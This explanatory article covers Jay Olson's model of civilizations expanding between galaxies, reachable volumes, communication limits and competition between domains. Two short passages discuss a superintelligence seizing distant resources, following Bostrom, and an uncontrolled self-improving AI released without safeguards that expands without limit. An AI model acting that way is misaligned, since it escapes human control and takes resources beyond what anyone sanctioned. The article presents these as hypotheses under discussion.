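# Jay Olson's model of expanding civilizations and the volume of space they can reach

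## What Olson set out to model, and the cosmology it needs

The physicist S. Jay Olson uses "expanding civilization" to mean one that spreads from its home galaxy in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light and uses the resources of each galaxy it reaches. His model represents every such civilization as a growing sphere in an expanding universe. Olson uses it to study how much of the universe each civilization can take, and how fast they fill it between them, if some do spread between galaxies. Most earlier models dealt with travel from star to star inside the Milky Way. No one has observed an expanding civilization, so the results are conditional on certain technologies working and on some civilization using them.

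Olson developed the model at Boise State University in Idaho. The first paper, *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), sets out the general framework and calculates how quickly life could fill space. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) considers how far away the nearest visible civilization is likely to be, and *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015) examines what shape and size it would have in the sky. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) discusses the prospects of a young civilization that sees an older one already expanding. A short letter, *Life-hostile conditions in the early universe can increase the present-day odds* (2017), argues that a more dangerous early universe can make a sighting more likely today.

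*Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (2018) then reduced the theory to formulas that can be worked by hand. Olson estimated how common expanding civilizations are in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020), using anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that we exist when and where we do. He and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to humanity's chances of expanding and its likely travel speed in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021). *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) covers how much conversation a distant colony can have with home.

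### Distances in an expanding universe

Distant galaxies are moving away from us and from each other because the space between them is stretching. The scale factor, a(t), measures this stretching. It equals 1 today, was smaller in the past, and will equal 2 when the distances between far-apart galaxies have doubled. Dividing a distance by the scale factor gives the comoving distance, which removes the effect of the expansion. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, compared galaxies to marks on a stretching rubber band. The gaps between the marks widen, but each mark keeps its place on the band, and comoving distance is based on those fixed places. Gravity holds smaller structures together, so the Milky Way will keep its 54 companions in the Local Group however large a(t) becomes.

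The expansion is also speeding up. In the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, this acceleration comes from dark energy, whose density stays constant as space grows. Ord explained that the growth of a(t) will approach an exponential, with lengths doubling about every 12 billion years.

Consider what this does to a ship. The galaxy MoM-z14, which the James Webb Space Telescope has photographed, is about 33.8 billion light years (Gly) away in comoving distance. Suppose a ship sets out for it today at very nearly the speed of light. In its first year it covers almost one comoving light year. When a(t) reaches 2, a year of flight gains only half a light year on the comoving map, and when a(t) reaches 4, a quarter. Once the steady doubling sets in, each 12-billion-year stretch of the voyage adds half as much as the stretch before, and a series that keeps halving has a finite sum. With the speed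 of light set to 1, the sum is

R_max = ∫ dt / a(t), from today to the infinite future, ≈ 16.6 Gly.

Even with unlimited time and fuel, the ship gets just under halfway to MoM-z14. We can see the galaxy only because its light left when the universe was about 280 million years old and it was much closer to us.

R_max is the distance to the event horizon. Olson described it as a "travel distance budget", and each stage of a mission uses part of it. Ord put the same limit at 16.5 Gly, using slightly different measured inputs, and calculated that fewer than 5 percent of the galaxies we can now observe lie inside it. About three more galaxies become unreachable each year. The horizon exists only if the expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord warned that the limits would need a new analysis if ΛCDM were replaced by a model without continued acceleration.

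### The assumptions and Olson's reasons for them

Olson assumed cautious physics and ambitious technology. In his model, nothing travels faster than light, and the universe begins as standard cosmology describes it. On scales above roughly 0.25 Gly, matter is spread evenly enough to treat the universe as uniform, so Olson can model a civilization larger than that as a sphere.

The essential technology is a spacecraft that can cross the space between galaxies and build copies of itself from what it finds on arrival. As evidence that such replication is possible, Olson remarked that living species already include many "self-replicating aircraft". The 2015 paper claims that the home world therefore has to supply exactly one probe for the whole project, since probes build each later generation from matter they find at their destinations. Thirty-five doublings turn one craft into more than 30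 billion, which exceeds the 20 billion or so galaxies that Ord estimated lie within the event horizon. The one-probe claim covers construction and launch but leaves out the work of inventing a machine that nobody yet knows how to build.

The craft must also maintain their speed, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows anything that coasts, relative to the galaxies it passes. In 2015 Olson imagined probes that gather fuel on the way and hold a constant speed. He cited work by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who found travel between galaxies not much harder or more resource-intensive than travel between stars. The later papers rely on a simpler scheme, in which craft hop from galaxy to galaxy and return to full speed at each launch. Olson put the stops at one thousand to ten thousand years and the flights at millions of years, so the stops hardly affect the average speed.

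A chain of hops between galaxies is longer than the direct route, and Olson measured how much longer using 44,215 galaxies from the Millennium Simulation, a computer model of cosmic structure. With jumps of up to 60 million light years, the shortest chain to a galaxy was on average 1.1 percent longer. A sphere growing at constant speed is therefore a good approximation, provided that every settled galaxy launches the next wave.

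In Olson's model, expanding civilizations appear at random places, independently of one another. He assumed that intelligence takes at least 4.5 billion years to evolve, and tied the rate at which civilizations appear to the number of Earth-like planets at least that old. Each civilization's territory grows as a sphere, so the geometry matches that of bubbles forming in a liquid that begins to boil. Olson took his formula for the unfilled fraction of space from physicists who had studied phase transitions of this kind in the early universe.

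Each civilization expands in every direction until it meets another, and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. In the 2015 paper, Olson justified this rule by assuming that technology advances to its physical limits in a short burst before expansion begins, so a latecomer has no better equipment for taking a galaxy from its first occupant. He later added that replicating craft would occupy a galaxy in less time than a rival needs to cross from the next one, so the boundary between civilizations is thin and very few galaxies are shared. The rule also assumes that neighbours neither share resources nor fight over them. Olson called this a default and left the strategy of such encounters to future work.

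### Why expand, and why only some need to

The broadest motive for expansion is that more matter and energy help with almost any goal. Olson argued that once a civilization reaches the limits of technology at home, it can increase its capabilities only by bringing in more resources, and that the longer it waits, the fewer galaxies it can reach, because they keep crossing the horizon. His speculative examples of projects on this scale include a brain about a billion light years across. He also pointed out that a civilization stays home only if all its members agree to, since a single group can start the expansion by launching a single craft.

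An artificial intelligence could have the same motive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine far more capable than people would have reason to gather distant resources even if its goals concerned only its home planet, since it could use them to build computers and fortifications. Olson quoted this argument but noted that colonies past a certain distance can never get a signal home, so a machine with purely local goals would gain nothing from them and would presumably stop expanding there. Expansion continues beyond that point if each settled galaxy has its own reasons for settling the next, and it would then continue even if values drifted over billions of years.

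The expansion doesn't have to be intentional. Olson described an accident in which a civilization switches on a self-improving AI with a crude goal, such as maximizing performance, and without adequate safeguards. The AI then has no reason to stop expanding at the edge of its planet or its galaxy. A year later, Olson wrote that even if advanced aliens tend to be monks who have given up all worldly gain, their accidents with superintelligence could be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe. He admitted that "civilization" is a poor word for the result but kept it for continuity.

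In 1983, Carl Sagan and William Newman argued against expansion in response to the physicist Frank Tipler, who held that self-replicating probes would already have filled the Milky Way if other intelligent beings existed. They doubted that advanced civilizations would want to expand this way, or would release machines that might multiply until they had consumed everything. Olson replied that the second worry applies to probes with primitive instructions, or with instructions that random copying errors can easily corrupt, and he saw no fundamental barrier to designing better ones. He did not dispute that many civilizations, perhaps most, turn inward, but he argued that these occupy a negligible share of the universe and do not obstruct those that expand.

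The model works better if expansion is rare, because early civilizations then have room to grow past the 0.25 Gly scale before they meet anyone. Olson noted the irony that a stronger tendency to stay home makes a cosmological description more apt for the civilizations that do expand. Olson and Ord later defined q as the fraction of civilizations at humanity's stage that go on to expand. Extinction and a preference for staying home both lower q.

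Olson made a stronger claim about civilizations that already span a galaxy, which he called the "expansion hypothesis". He argued that stopping at the galaxy's edge would need a special explanation, because these civilizations have mastered travel between stars, have no deep aversion to growth, and value distant resources. A mild preference for going further, in any one of some hundred billion solar systems, would be enough to start the next stage. He called the hypothesis "far from self-evident", and said that his estimates would need revision if only one such civilization in a thousand expanded further. None of this establishes that q is above zero. If every civilization dies out or stays home, the formulas are still correct, but there are no expanding civilizations for them to describe.

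### From five parameters to two

The 2015 framework allows several types of expanding civilization, each with its own speed and behavior. Five numbers define a scenario with a single type. Olson chose the default values below for convenient timescales and does not claim that they are probable.

| Parameter | Meaning | 2015 default | 2018 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Overall scale of the appearance rate | 0.01 per Gly³ per billion years | Kept |
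| v | Expansion speed, as a fraction of the speed of light | 0.5 | Kept |
| T | Delay between first arrival and visible change | 100 million years | Dropped |
| A | Fraction of cosmic matter available as fuel | 0.025 | Dropped |
| Γ | Rate at which that fuel becomes radiation | Half in 10 billion years | Dropped |

In the back-of-an-envelope paper, Olson dropped the last three because they barely alter what an astronomer would see. A and Γ affect the universe as a whole, since turning matter into radiation slightly slows the expansion of space. But in the scenarios Olson computed in 2015, the scale factor changed by at most about one part in a thousand.

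The delay T makes the visible edge of a civilization appear to advance faster than its first probes. The probes move at v, and the edge follows a time T later, when space has stretched a little, so its speed is v multiplied by a(t)/a(t − T). Space is now expanding by about 7 percent per billion years, so a delay of 100 million years, which Olson considered extremely long for settling a galaxy, raises the speed by only about 0.7 percent. The visible edge can move faster than light only if the front is very fast and the build-up very slow. With v at 0.94 of the speed of light and T at 800 million years, Olson found that the edge would have outrun light until the universe was about 11.5 billion years old, and no one outside could have seen it before it reached them. This breaks no physical law, because the probes that carry the instructions always travel slower than light.

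Olson assumes that all civilizations expand at the same speed, v. He argued that engineers already regard interstellar probes at 0.2 of the speed of light as practical, while the resources needed to go faster become infinite at some speed below that of light. Those resources should begin to rise steeply at nearly the same speed for every mature civilization, and one that wants to gain as much as possible will travel close to the limit. The figure of 0.2 comes from Breakthrough Starshot, a project for tiny probes that would fly past a nearby star without stopping, which is much easier than landing a machine that can copy itself. Even if the limit is the same for everyone, nobody knows what it is. Because volume grows with the cube of speed, a civilization expanding at nearly the speed of light could take almost 125 times as much space as one expanding at 0.2 of it.

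This leaves α, v and a curve, F(t), for how the appearance rate rises and falls over cosmic time. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) simplifies the model in a similar way, describing its own version as a "deliberately minimal specialization" of Olson's framework, with separate galaxies in place of continuous space. Of the two numbers, α is much less certain. It cannot exceed the rate at which civilizations at humanity's stage appear, and Olson and Ord treated every power of ten from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰ per Gly³ per billion years as equally plausible for that rate.

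## How far one civilization can spread

Take a civilization with no rivals whose frontier moves at a constant speed v past the galaxies it meets. In a short interval dt the frontier advances by v dt, which is v dt / a(t) in comoving distance. Adding up these steps gives the final radius of the domain:

R = v ∫ dt / a(t), from the starting time to the infinite future.

For a start today the integral is R_max, so the radius is v × 16.6 Gly and the reachable volume is

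V = (4π/3)(v R_max)³ ≈ 19,000 v³ Gly³.

To turn volume into galaxies, Ord used a density of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light years, which the astronomer Christopher Conselice and colleagues had estimated in 2016. That is 900,000 galaxies per Gly³. For a launch today, the limits are then:

| Expansion speed (fraction of light speed) | Final radius (Gly) | Reachable volume (Gly³) | Galaxies |
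|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 19 | 17 million |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 150 | 140 million |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 2,400 | 2.2 billion |
| 0.8 | 13.3 | 9,800 | 8.8 billion |
| Just under 1 | 16.6 | 19,000 | 17 billion |

Ord estimated that 17.5 billion galaxies could be reached at the speed of light, which he rounded to 20 billion because the true number is uncertain. Galaxies vary greatly in size, and surveys may miss many small, faint ones.

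A domain that grows at a tenth of the speed of light still reaches a volume of 19 Gly³, about 19,000 times that of the Virgo supercluster, which Olson put at roughly 0.001 Gly³. The rule that volume grows with the cube of speed fails at much lower speeds. At 2 percent of light speed, the frontier gets only about 0.3 Gly from home, where the local arrangement of galaxies still matters. Below about 0.2 percent, a craft leaving Earth's part of the Milky Way cannot escape the galaxy.

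Ord named the largest of these spheres the "affectable universe", because it contains everything an action on Earth today could ever influence. About a third of its volume lies more than 14.4 Gly away, where galaxies are already receding from us faster than light. A fast enough craft can still reach some of them, because the space behind it expands as it travels, so its distance from Earth eventually grows faster than light too.

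The reachable sphere contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, but Ord pointed out that about 98 percent of its matter is dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies. Nobody knows how to use either. The reachable volume therefore sets an upper limit on a civilization's resources, and the amount it could actually use may be much smaller.

### The cost of waiting

A later start removes the first part of the integral. Since a(t) is 1 today, a delay of a billion years reduces R_max by about 1 Gly. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the proportional loss is three times 1/16.6, which is about 18 percent per billion years or one part in 5.5 billion per year. The speed v cancels out, so slow and fast civilizations lose the same share.

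The loss slows as a(t) grows. A delay of one billion years reduces the reachable volume by about 16.5 percent, and a delay of ten billion years reduces it by about 83 percent. Ord's rounded figures are 20 and 80 percent.

Ord asked whether this is a reason to hurry and answered "Not really." A million years of delay reduces the reachable volume by one part in five thousand. He argued that waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves the speed of the craft, the chance of surviving until launch or the quality of what the civilization builds by one part in 5 billion. An even smaller gain in speed is enough. The final radius is v times R_max, so craft that are 1 percent faster make up for a wait of about 170 million years.

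Stars keep burning in the meantime, but less than 0.1 percent of their mass ever becomes starlight. Ord considered this loss insignificant for a civilization that can release a reasonable fraction of the energy in ordinary matter, for example by dropping the matter into black holes.

Olson had concluded differently in 2015, writing that for projects larger than a galaxy cluster "it is advantageous to move as quickly and aggressively as possible". Ord's answer is better for a civilization alone in its part of the universe, since almost any improvement is worth more than the galaxies lost while making it. But an early start is worth far more when there are rivals.

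Without rivals, a civilization gains surprisingly little from starting very early. In Olson's model of planet formation, the earliest civilizations appear at a cosmic age of about 7.5 Gyr, when a(t) was about 0.6. A civilization that set out then, more than 6 billion years ago, had an R_max of about 24.8 Gly and could reach 3.3 times the volume available today. Most of the loss in range happened before any civilization existed. Light that left at the Big Bang could eventually cover about 63 Gly, some 38 Gly more than a civilization starting at 7.5 Gyr could reach.

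In the far future, the reachable radius shrinks exponentially. It halves about every 12 billion years, which cuts the volume by a factor of eight. Ord calculates that after about 150 billion years, not even light will be able to travel from the Local Group to the next group of galaxies. Craft limited to 2 percent of light speed will be unable to make the trip after about 80 billion years.

A civilization that starts now would reach most of the galaxies it will ever reach well before then. Ord calculated that, at any constant speed, it would reach half of them within 30 billion years, 90 percent within 60 billion and 99 percent within 100 billion. New stars will still be forming at that time, and the smallest existing ones will burn for trillions of years.

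### Hopping or coasting

All these figures assume that v stays constant. A coasting craft loses momentum in proportion to 1/a(t), so v/√(1 − v²) falls at the same rate. By the time distances in the universe have doubled, a craft launched at 0.5 of light speed has slowed to 0.28, while one launched at 0.99 still moves at 0.96. Craft that hop between galaxies avoid most of this loss.

Olson estimated that for a craft launched today at a tenth of light speed over a hop of 100 million light years, slowing while coasting changes the travel time by a fraction of a percent. The error does not build up from one hop to the next. Craft lose a little more speed on later hops. When the scale factor a(t) reaches 10, a hop of 60 million comoving light years covers an actual distance of at least 600 million light years, and a craft launched at half the speed of light loses about 5 percent of its speed before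 it arrives.

The detours also matter little, reducing the final volume by only about 3 percent. In Olson's galaxy simulation, they added 1.1 percent to the distance travelled, with a standard deviation of 0.85 percent. The simulated home galaxy had 148 others within one jump. The sample extended just 0.5 Gly from home, but that is larger than the scale at which matter evens out, so there is no obvious reason for the percentage to be much higher on longer routes.

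Launching directly to every galaxy gives much lower totals. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) proposed sending craft from our solar system straight to each reachable galaxy, without stopping to launch more along the way. They calculated that about six hours of the Sun's output would power all the launches, even for the design that needs the most energy. They considered three speeds, which depend on the rocket that brakes the craft on arrival: 0.5 of light speed with nuclear fission, 0.8 with fusion and 0.99 with antimatter.

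| Launch speed | Radius with hopping (Gly) | Radius with one coasting flight (Gly) | Galaxies with hopping | Galaxies in Armstrong and Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 2.2 billion | 116 million |
| 0.8 | 13.3 | 7.6 | 8.8 billion | 762 million |
| 0.99 | 16.4 | 13.3 | 16.7 billion | 4.13 billion |

At half the speed of light, hopping reaches about 19 times as many galaxies. Most of the difference arises because coasting craft slow down, which cuts the radius roughly in half and the volume by a factor of more than eight. Armstrong and Sandberg also counted only bright galaxies, at less than half of Ord's density, which accounts for another factor of about 2.2. Their older cosmological measurements, which put the event horizon at about 15.5 Gly, have a small effect. At 0.99 of light speed, coasting craft lose little speed, and the difference shrinks to a factor of four.

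Armstrong and Sandberg preferred direct flights partly because a zigzag course takes longer. Olson's test suggests this is a weak reason, because the loss from zigzagging is about 1 percent, while coasting halves the range of slower craft.

Their plan does need far fewer generations of settlers. Two or three stages are enough to reach every star, and they argued that this leaves less opportunity for a civilization's goals to change. With jumps of 60 million light years, reaching the edge of an 8.3 Gly domain takes at least 138 successive launches. These craft also have to brake from nearly full speed at every stop, whereas a slow craft on a long coasting flight loses much of its speed without braking.

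Dust also makes long flights risky, because a tiny grain can destroy a craft moving at 0.99 of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed for 40 craft per galaxy at this speed so that one would arrive. The number needed grows exponentially with distance and with the density of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to roughly a quadrillion for the farthest galaxies. Even with that much dust, the same formula gives about six in seven craft surviving a jump of 60 million light years. Hopping is therefore much less sensitive to the amount of dust between galaxies, which is uncertain.

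### Which colonies can signal home

Much of a large domain can never contact the galaxy that founded it. Olson worked out the limit by treating R_max as a budget. While a craft travels a distance R at speed v, light could have travelled R/v, so the flight uses up R/v. Each signal between the new colony and home uses up another R. If exactly n signals are possible, one after the other, then

R/v + nR = R_max, and therefore R_n = vR_max / (1 + vn).

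R_0 is the radius of the civilization's final domain. R_1 is the greatest distance from which a new colony can get one signal home, and R_2 is the greatest distance at which it can also receive a reply. The share of the final volume inside R_n is 1/(1 + vn)³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light.

At half the speed of light, a civilization can expand to a radius R_0 of 8.3 Gly, but its colonies can signal home only from within R_1, about 5.5 Gly. Only 30 percent of the final volume lies inside R_1, so colonies in the other 70 percent can never signal home. One eighth of the volume is close enough for a colony to signal home and receive a reply. The share that cannot signal home rises with expansion speed, from 42 percent at 0.2 of light speed to 50 percent at 0.26 and about 88 percent near the speed of light, because a faster frontier settles more distant galaxies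 while signals home still travel at the speed of light.

Colonies in nearby galaxies could exchange many messages with the Milky Way before the expansion of the universe cut them off. Olson calculated a total of about 2,770 messages for NGC 300, a galaxy about 6 million light years away, and about 70 for the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away.

The limit applies only to signals sent towards home. In a domain that grows at half the speed of light, any light that leaves home during about the next 12 billion years can reach every galaxy the civilization will ever settle. The founders could send advice or instructions to all their colonies for that long, but they would never learn how most of the colonies responded.

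R_1 is therefore where a superintelligence with purely local goals would stop expanding. It also gains less from higher speed. The volume inside R_1 grows as (v/(1 + v))³, so going from 0.2 of light speed to nearly 1 multiplies it by 27, while the full domain grows by a factor of 125. If the superintelligence needs building material as well as information, and the cargo returns at the same speed v, the material must come from within a radius of vR_max/2. That region has one eighth of the full domain's volume at any speed.

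Founders may still want settlement beyond R_1 if they value what happens there for its own sake. Olson compared this to having descendants. Parents may hope their children will support them in old age. Nobody can expect this from a great-great-grandchild, but people still want to leave their distant descendants a better world. He suggested that the region beyond the horizon "may be the most important part of humanity's cosmic legacy".

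The comparison shows that someone can care about a place they will never hear from. It is less reassuring for founders who want something specific to happen there, because they could not find out that a distant colony had gone wrong, let alone correct it.

### If dark energy is not constant

Whether R_max is finite depends on w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. In ΛCDM, w is always −1. If dark energy with a constant w above −1 dominates the universe, a(t) grows as t raised to the power 2/(3(1 + w)). The integral of 1/a(t) is then finite only if this power is greater than 1, which requires w to be below −1/3.

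Ord also put the boundary at w = −1/3, where w is the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. If w is between −1 and −1/3, the expansion of the universe still accelerates, and a civilization can reach only a finite number of galaxies. If w is above −1/3, there is no such limit. If w is below −1, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms in a "Big Rip", which leaves a civilization much less time. When Ord wrote in 2021, measurements put w within about 10 percent of −1.

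The evidence has since become less favorable to ΛCDM. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps galaxies to measure how the universe has expanded. Its second set of results, in March 2025, used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars. According to *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025), the DESI maps alone give only 2σ evidence that dark energy is changing. Here σ is the size of a typical random error, and physicists usually ask for 5σ before they claim a discovery.

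Other measurements strengthen the signal. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) lists 3.1σ for DESI combined with the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Adding data from exploding stars (supernovae) gave between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on which of three catalogues was used. After astronomers recalibrated the supernova data, the range narrowed to 3.2σ to 3.3σ, which lowered the highest figure but left a signal that is hard to dismiss.

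Later reports from 2026 have not settled whether dark energy is changing. In June, *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) reported that the continuing acceleration had been reaffirmed. In September, *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) described a new catalogue that again favours changing dark energy. According to *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), the final results of another large galaxy survey also don't quite fit the standard theory.

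The usual fit to the DESI data lets w vary with the scale factor as w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a). The combined data favour w₀ of about −0.7 and w_a of about −1, which means w is about −0.7 today and rises as the universe expands. If the formula held forever, the acceleration would end in about 4 billion years and dark energy would fade away. Light leaving Earth today would pass 16.6 Gly after roughly 30 billion years and continue without limit.

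This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because cosmologists chose the formula to describe past expansion, and it makes w increase without bound in the future. *DESI Dark Secrets* calls this behaviour odd and explores physical models that match the data without it. The horizon depends on the entire future of a(t), which no survey can observe. Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) mentions the remote possibility of a "Big Crunch", in which the universe eventually collapses. Travel distances would then be finite again, because time would end.

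If the horizon disappeared, waiting would no longer put any galaxy permanently out of reach, and every colony could eventually signal home. Ord doubted that one civilization would gain unlimited resources even then, because most matter may decay before anyone arrives to use it. In a large enough universe, each expanding civilization would also eventually meet others on every side, however rare such civilizations are.

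## How competing civilizations divide the universe

A civilization with rivals keeps only the galaxies it reaches first. That number depends on how much space the others have already taken, so Olson first calculated how quickly all expanding civilizations together would fill the universe. His formula comes from the physics of phase transitions, in which bubbles of a new state grow and run into each other until none of the old state remains. In his model, the bubbles are domains, their walls are the civilizations' frontiers, and the rate at which bubbles form is the appearance rate, f(t).

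### Deriving the unfilled fraction

Let g(t) be the fraction of space that no civilization has reached by time t. It is also the probability that a point chosen at random is still empty. A civilization that starts at an earlier time t′ can reach the point by time t only if it starts close enough, inside a sphere around the point with volume

V(t′,t) = (4π/3)(v ∫ dt″/a(t″))³, with the integral running from t′ to t.

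During a short interval dt′, the expected number of civilizations starting inside this sphere is f(t′)V(t′,t)dt′. Because this number is tiny, the probability that none starts there is 1 − f(t′)V(t′,t)dt′. The point stays empty only if none starts there in any of the intervals up to t, so the next step is to multiply all these probabilities together. A product of many factors just below 1 becomes an exponential:

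g(t) = exp(−∫ f(t′)V(t′,t)dt′), with the integral running from the Big Bang to t.

The integral is the average number of civilizations that would have reached the point if they could all pass through one another. About 37 percent of space is still empty when this average is 1, and about 5 percent when it is 3.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the starts are independent, but a civilization prevents others from starting in the galaxies it has occupied. Olson solved this with a method from the physicists Alan Guth, Henry Tye and Erick Weinberg. He made the starts independent by adding imaginary civilizations that appear in occupied space at the usual rate, and he let all the spheres overlap. An imaginary sphere that starts inside a real one and grows at the same speed never extends beyond it, so the unfilled fraction stays the same.

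This method fails when civilizations expand at different speeds, because a fast imaginary sphere can outgrow the slow real one that contains it. For mixtures of speeds, Olson solved a set of linked equations that track only real civilizations. He also considered an alternative formula from physics, in which two colliding bubbles keep growing as if neither had lost any room, but rejected it because a civilization's speed comes from the design of its probes, and a collision does not speed them up.

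### When civilizations appear

Olson built the curve F(t) from a simplified version of a planet-formation model by the astronomer Charles Lineweaver. Star formation climbs steeply until the universe is 3 Gyr old, then falls to a tenth of its peak by today. Stars also make the heavy elements that rocky planets need, so Olson measured the supply of these elements by the total star formation up to a given time. Multiplying this supply by the rate of star formation at that time gives the rate at which Earth-like planets form.

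Olson then allowed time for intelligence to evolve by counting only planets older than 4.5 Gyr, roughly the time it took on Earth, and younger than 6 Gyr, when a Sun-like star makes its planet uninhabitable. F(t) is proportional to the number of planets in this age range. It is negligible until about 7.5 Gyr after the Big Bang and peaks at around 11 Gyr.

The curve relies heavily on the single case of Earth. Olson noted that a longer window for evolution would move the peak later but have little effect on the universe up to now, while a shorter minimum time would make the first civilizations appear earlier. In the 2018 version, he replaced the curve with straight lines that rise from zero at 7 Gyr to 1 at 11 Gyr and return to zero at 26 Gyr. He also tried a curve that stays at 1 after the peak, to represent life around small red stars that burn for trillions of years. The two curves gave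 almost identical results for the present day.

### Speed against numbers

The volume of every sphere is proportional to v³, and the number of spheres is proportional to α. The formula therefore simplifies to g(t) = exp(−αv³s(t)), where s(t) depends only on F(t) and the expansion of the universe. Olson calculated that s is 1,268 Gly³ Gyr today, so

unfilled fraction today = exp(−1,268 αv³), with α per Gly³ per Gyr.

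If civilizations expand at a tenth of the speed, they must be a thousand times more common to fill space equally fast. For them to have filled half the universe by now, α would have to be about 0.55 if they expand at a tenth of light speed, 0.0044 at half light speed and 0.00055 near light speed.

One of Olson's 2015 scenarios compares civilizations that expand at half the speed of light with a type that expands at 1 percent of light speed but is 100,000 times more common. The slow type's αv³ (its rate of appearance times its speed cubed) is 80 percent of the fast type's, so as a group it competes on nearly equal terms. But each slow civilization ends up with a domain on the order of 100,000 times smaller than a fast one's.

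The astronomer David Kipping of Columbia University reached similar results with a simpler model in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*. It has three parameters: the rate at which each galaxy produces a "seed", the speed at which the seed's influence spreads, and the earliest time at which seeds can appear. A seed can be a self-replicating probe or anything else that spreads and stops new observers from arising. With a start at 4.5 Gyr, half of all galaxies are taken by today if the share that has ever produced a seed is:

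- one in a million, when the influence spreads at a tenth of light speed
- one in a billion, when it spreads at nearly light speed.

A start date of 4.5 Gyr is optimistic about how early technological life could arise, because Earth took about that long to produce a technological species and the date leaves no time for planets to form first. Kipping preferred it because he expected evolution to be faster on some planets than on Earth. His more cautious start date is 7.3 Gyr, based on the rocky planets of Kepler-444, a star about 11 billion years old. With that later start and expansion at a tenth of light speed, filling half of space requires one galaxy in 240,000 to produce an expanding civilization.

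The thresholds also depend on what counts as a galaxy. Kipping assumed about 290,000 galaxies per Gly³, a third of Ord's figure. With Ord's density, a threshold of one in a million becomes one in three million.

Unlike Olson, Kipping leaves out mixed speeds, the delay before settled galaxies change, the use of matter as fuel and any effect on cosmic expansion. He also replaces F(t) with a constant rate. In Olson's units, Kipping's cautious case requires about 0.19 seeds per Gly³ per Gyr, compared with 0.55 using Olson's F(t). Most of the difference is because Kipping's rate starts at full strength, while Olson's takes about four billion years to build up, and the earliest seeds fill the most space. Kipping also includes the chance that a galaxy produces its own seed, which is unnecessary in a model of continuous space. At the half-filling threshold, this accounts for only about one galaxy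 in a million.

Civilizations occupy about half of the universe today only if α falls within a narrow range. With ten times as many seeds as that requires, they occupy 99.9 percent, and with a tenth as many, about 7 percent. Since nobody knows α to within many powers of ten, most of the possible values give a universe that is either almost empty or almost full.

### What a newcomer gets

In Olson's default scenario from 2015, where v is 0.5 and α is 0.01, the universe is about 88 percent saturated today. The short formula gives 80 percent for the same α and v, mainly because the 2015 curve peaks at about 1.5 instead of 1.

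A civilization that starts today in one of the remaining gaps ends up with a volume of 0.31 Gly³ on average. A sphere of that volume would have a radius of 0.42 Gly and contain about 280,000 galaxies. Without rivals, the civilization would get about 2,400 Gly³.

Very early civilizations take several hundred times as much volume as this newcomer. Without rivals, starting at 7.5 Gyr yields only 3.3 times as much volume as starting today, so nearly all of the first-mover advantage comes from competition. Averaged over the intervening 6 billion years, each billion years of delay shrinks the expected domain by roughly 60 percent with competition, compared with about 18 percent for a civilization alone. Even with competition, a million years of delay would shrink the expected domain by only about one part in a thousand, which a small improvement in the spacecraft could offset.

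Competition also affects where a civilization should send its craft. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) argues that the best targets are at about the typical distance between civilizations. Closer galaxies are probably unclaimed, but there are few of them, and other civilizations will have claimed many of the more distant ones by the time a craft arrives.

Civilizations that burn matter also slow the expansion of space slightly, because the pressure of the radiation they produce adds to its gravitational pull. Olson assumed that they burn between 1 and 5 percent of cosmic matter. In his mildest case, the scale factor changed by only about one part in 100,000, far below the maximum of one part in a thousand. The expansion rate later returns to normal as dark energy comes to dominate, but the universe is permanently a little smaller than it would have been.

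### When two domains meet

Averages give little information about a particular neighbour, so Olson also worked out the case of a newcomer that sees one rival just starting to expand.

Suppose the rival is 3 Gly away. By the time its light reaches the newcomer, its frontier has advanced 3v Gly, leaving a gap of 3(1 − v) Gly. From then on both frontiers move at the same speed, so wherever they meet, the rival has travelled 3v Gly farther than the newcomer. Points whose distances from two fixed places differ by a constant amount form a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that here curves around the newcomer.

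Olson's volume formula, with his event horizon distance of 16.7 Gly, gives these results:

| Shared speed (fraction of light speed) | Gap at the newcomer's start (Gly) | Volume without the rival (Gly³) | Volume with the rival (Gly³) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 530 | 290 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2,400 | 860 | 35% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 8,200 | 1,350 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 14,200 | 910 | 6% |
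| 0.99 | 0.03 | 18,900 | 120 | 0.6% |

The newcomer does best when the shared speed limit is about 0.74 of light speed. A higher limit lets it travel farther, but the rival also covers more of the distance before its light arrives. At 0.99, the rival is only 30 million light years away when the newcomer first sees it, and the frontiers meet halfway. The bowl also becomes narrower as the limit rises. At half light speed, the newcomer can expand without ever meeting the rival in any direction within 60 degrees of directly away from it, compared with about 8 degrees at 0.99.

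The rival's distance has surprisingly little effect on how much space the newcomer gets. At an expansion speed of 0.75 of light speed, the newcomer gets about 1,060 Gly³ if the rival is 0.25 Gly away and about 1,890 Gly³ if it is 8 Gly away, which Olson considered the greatest plausible distance. A more distant rival leaves more room, but it has also had a longer head start because its light has taken longer to arrive.

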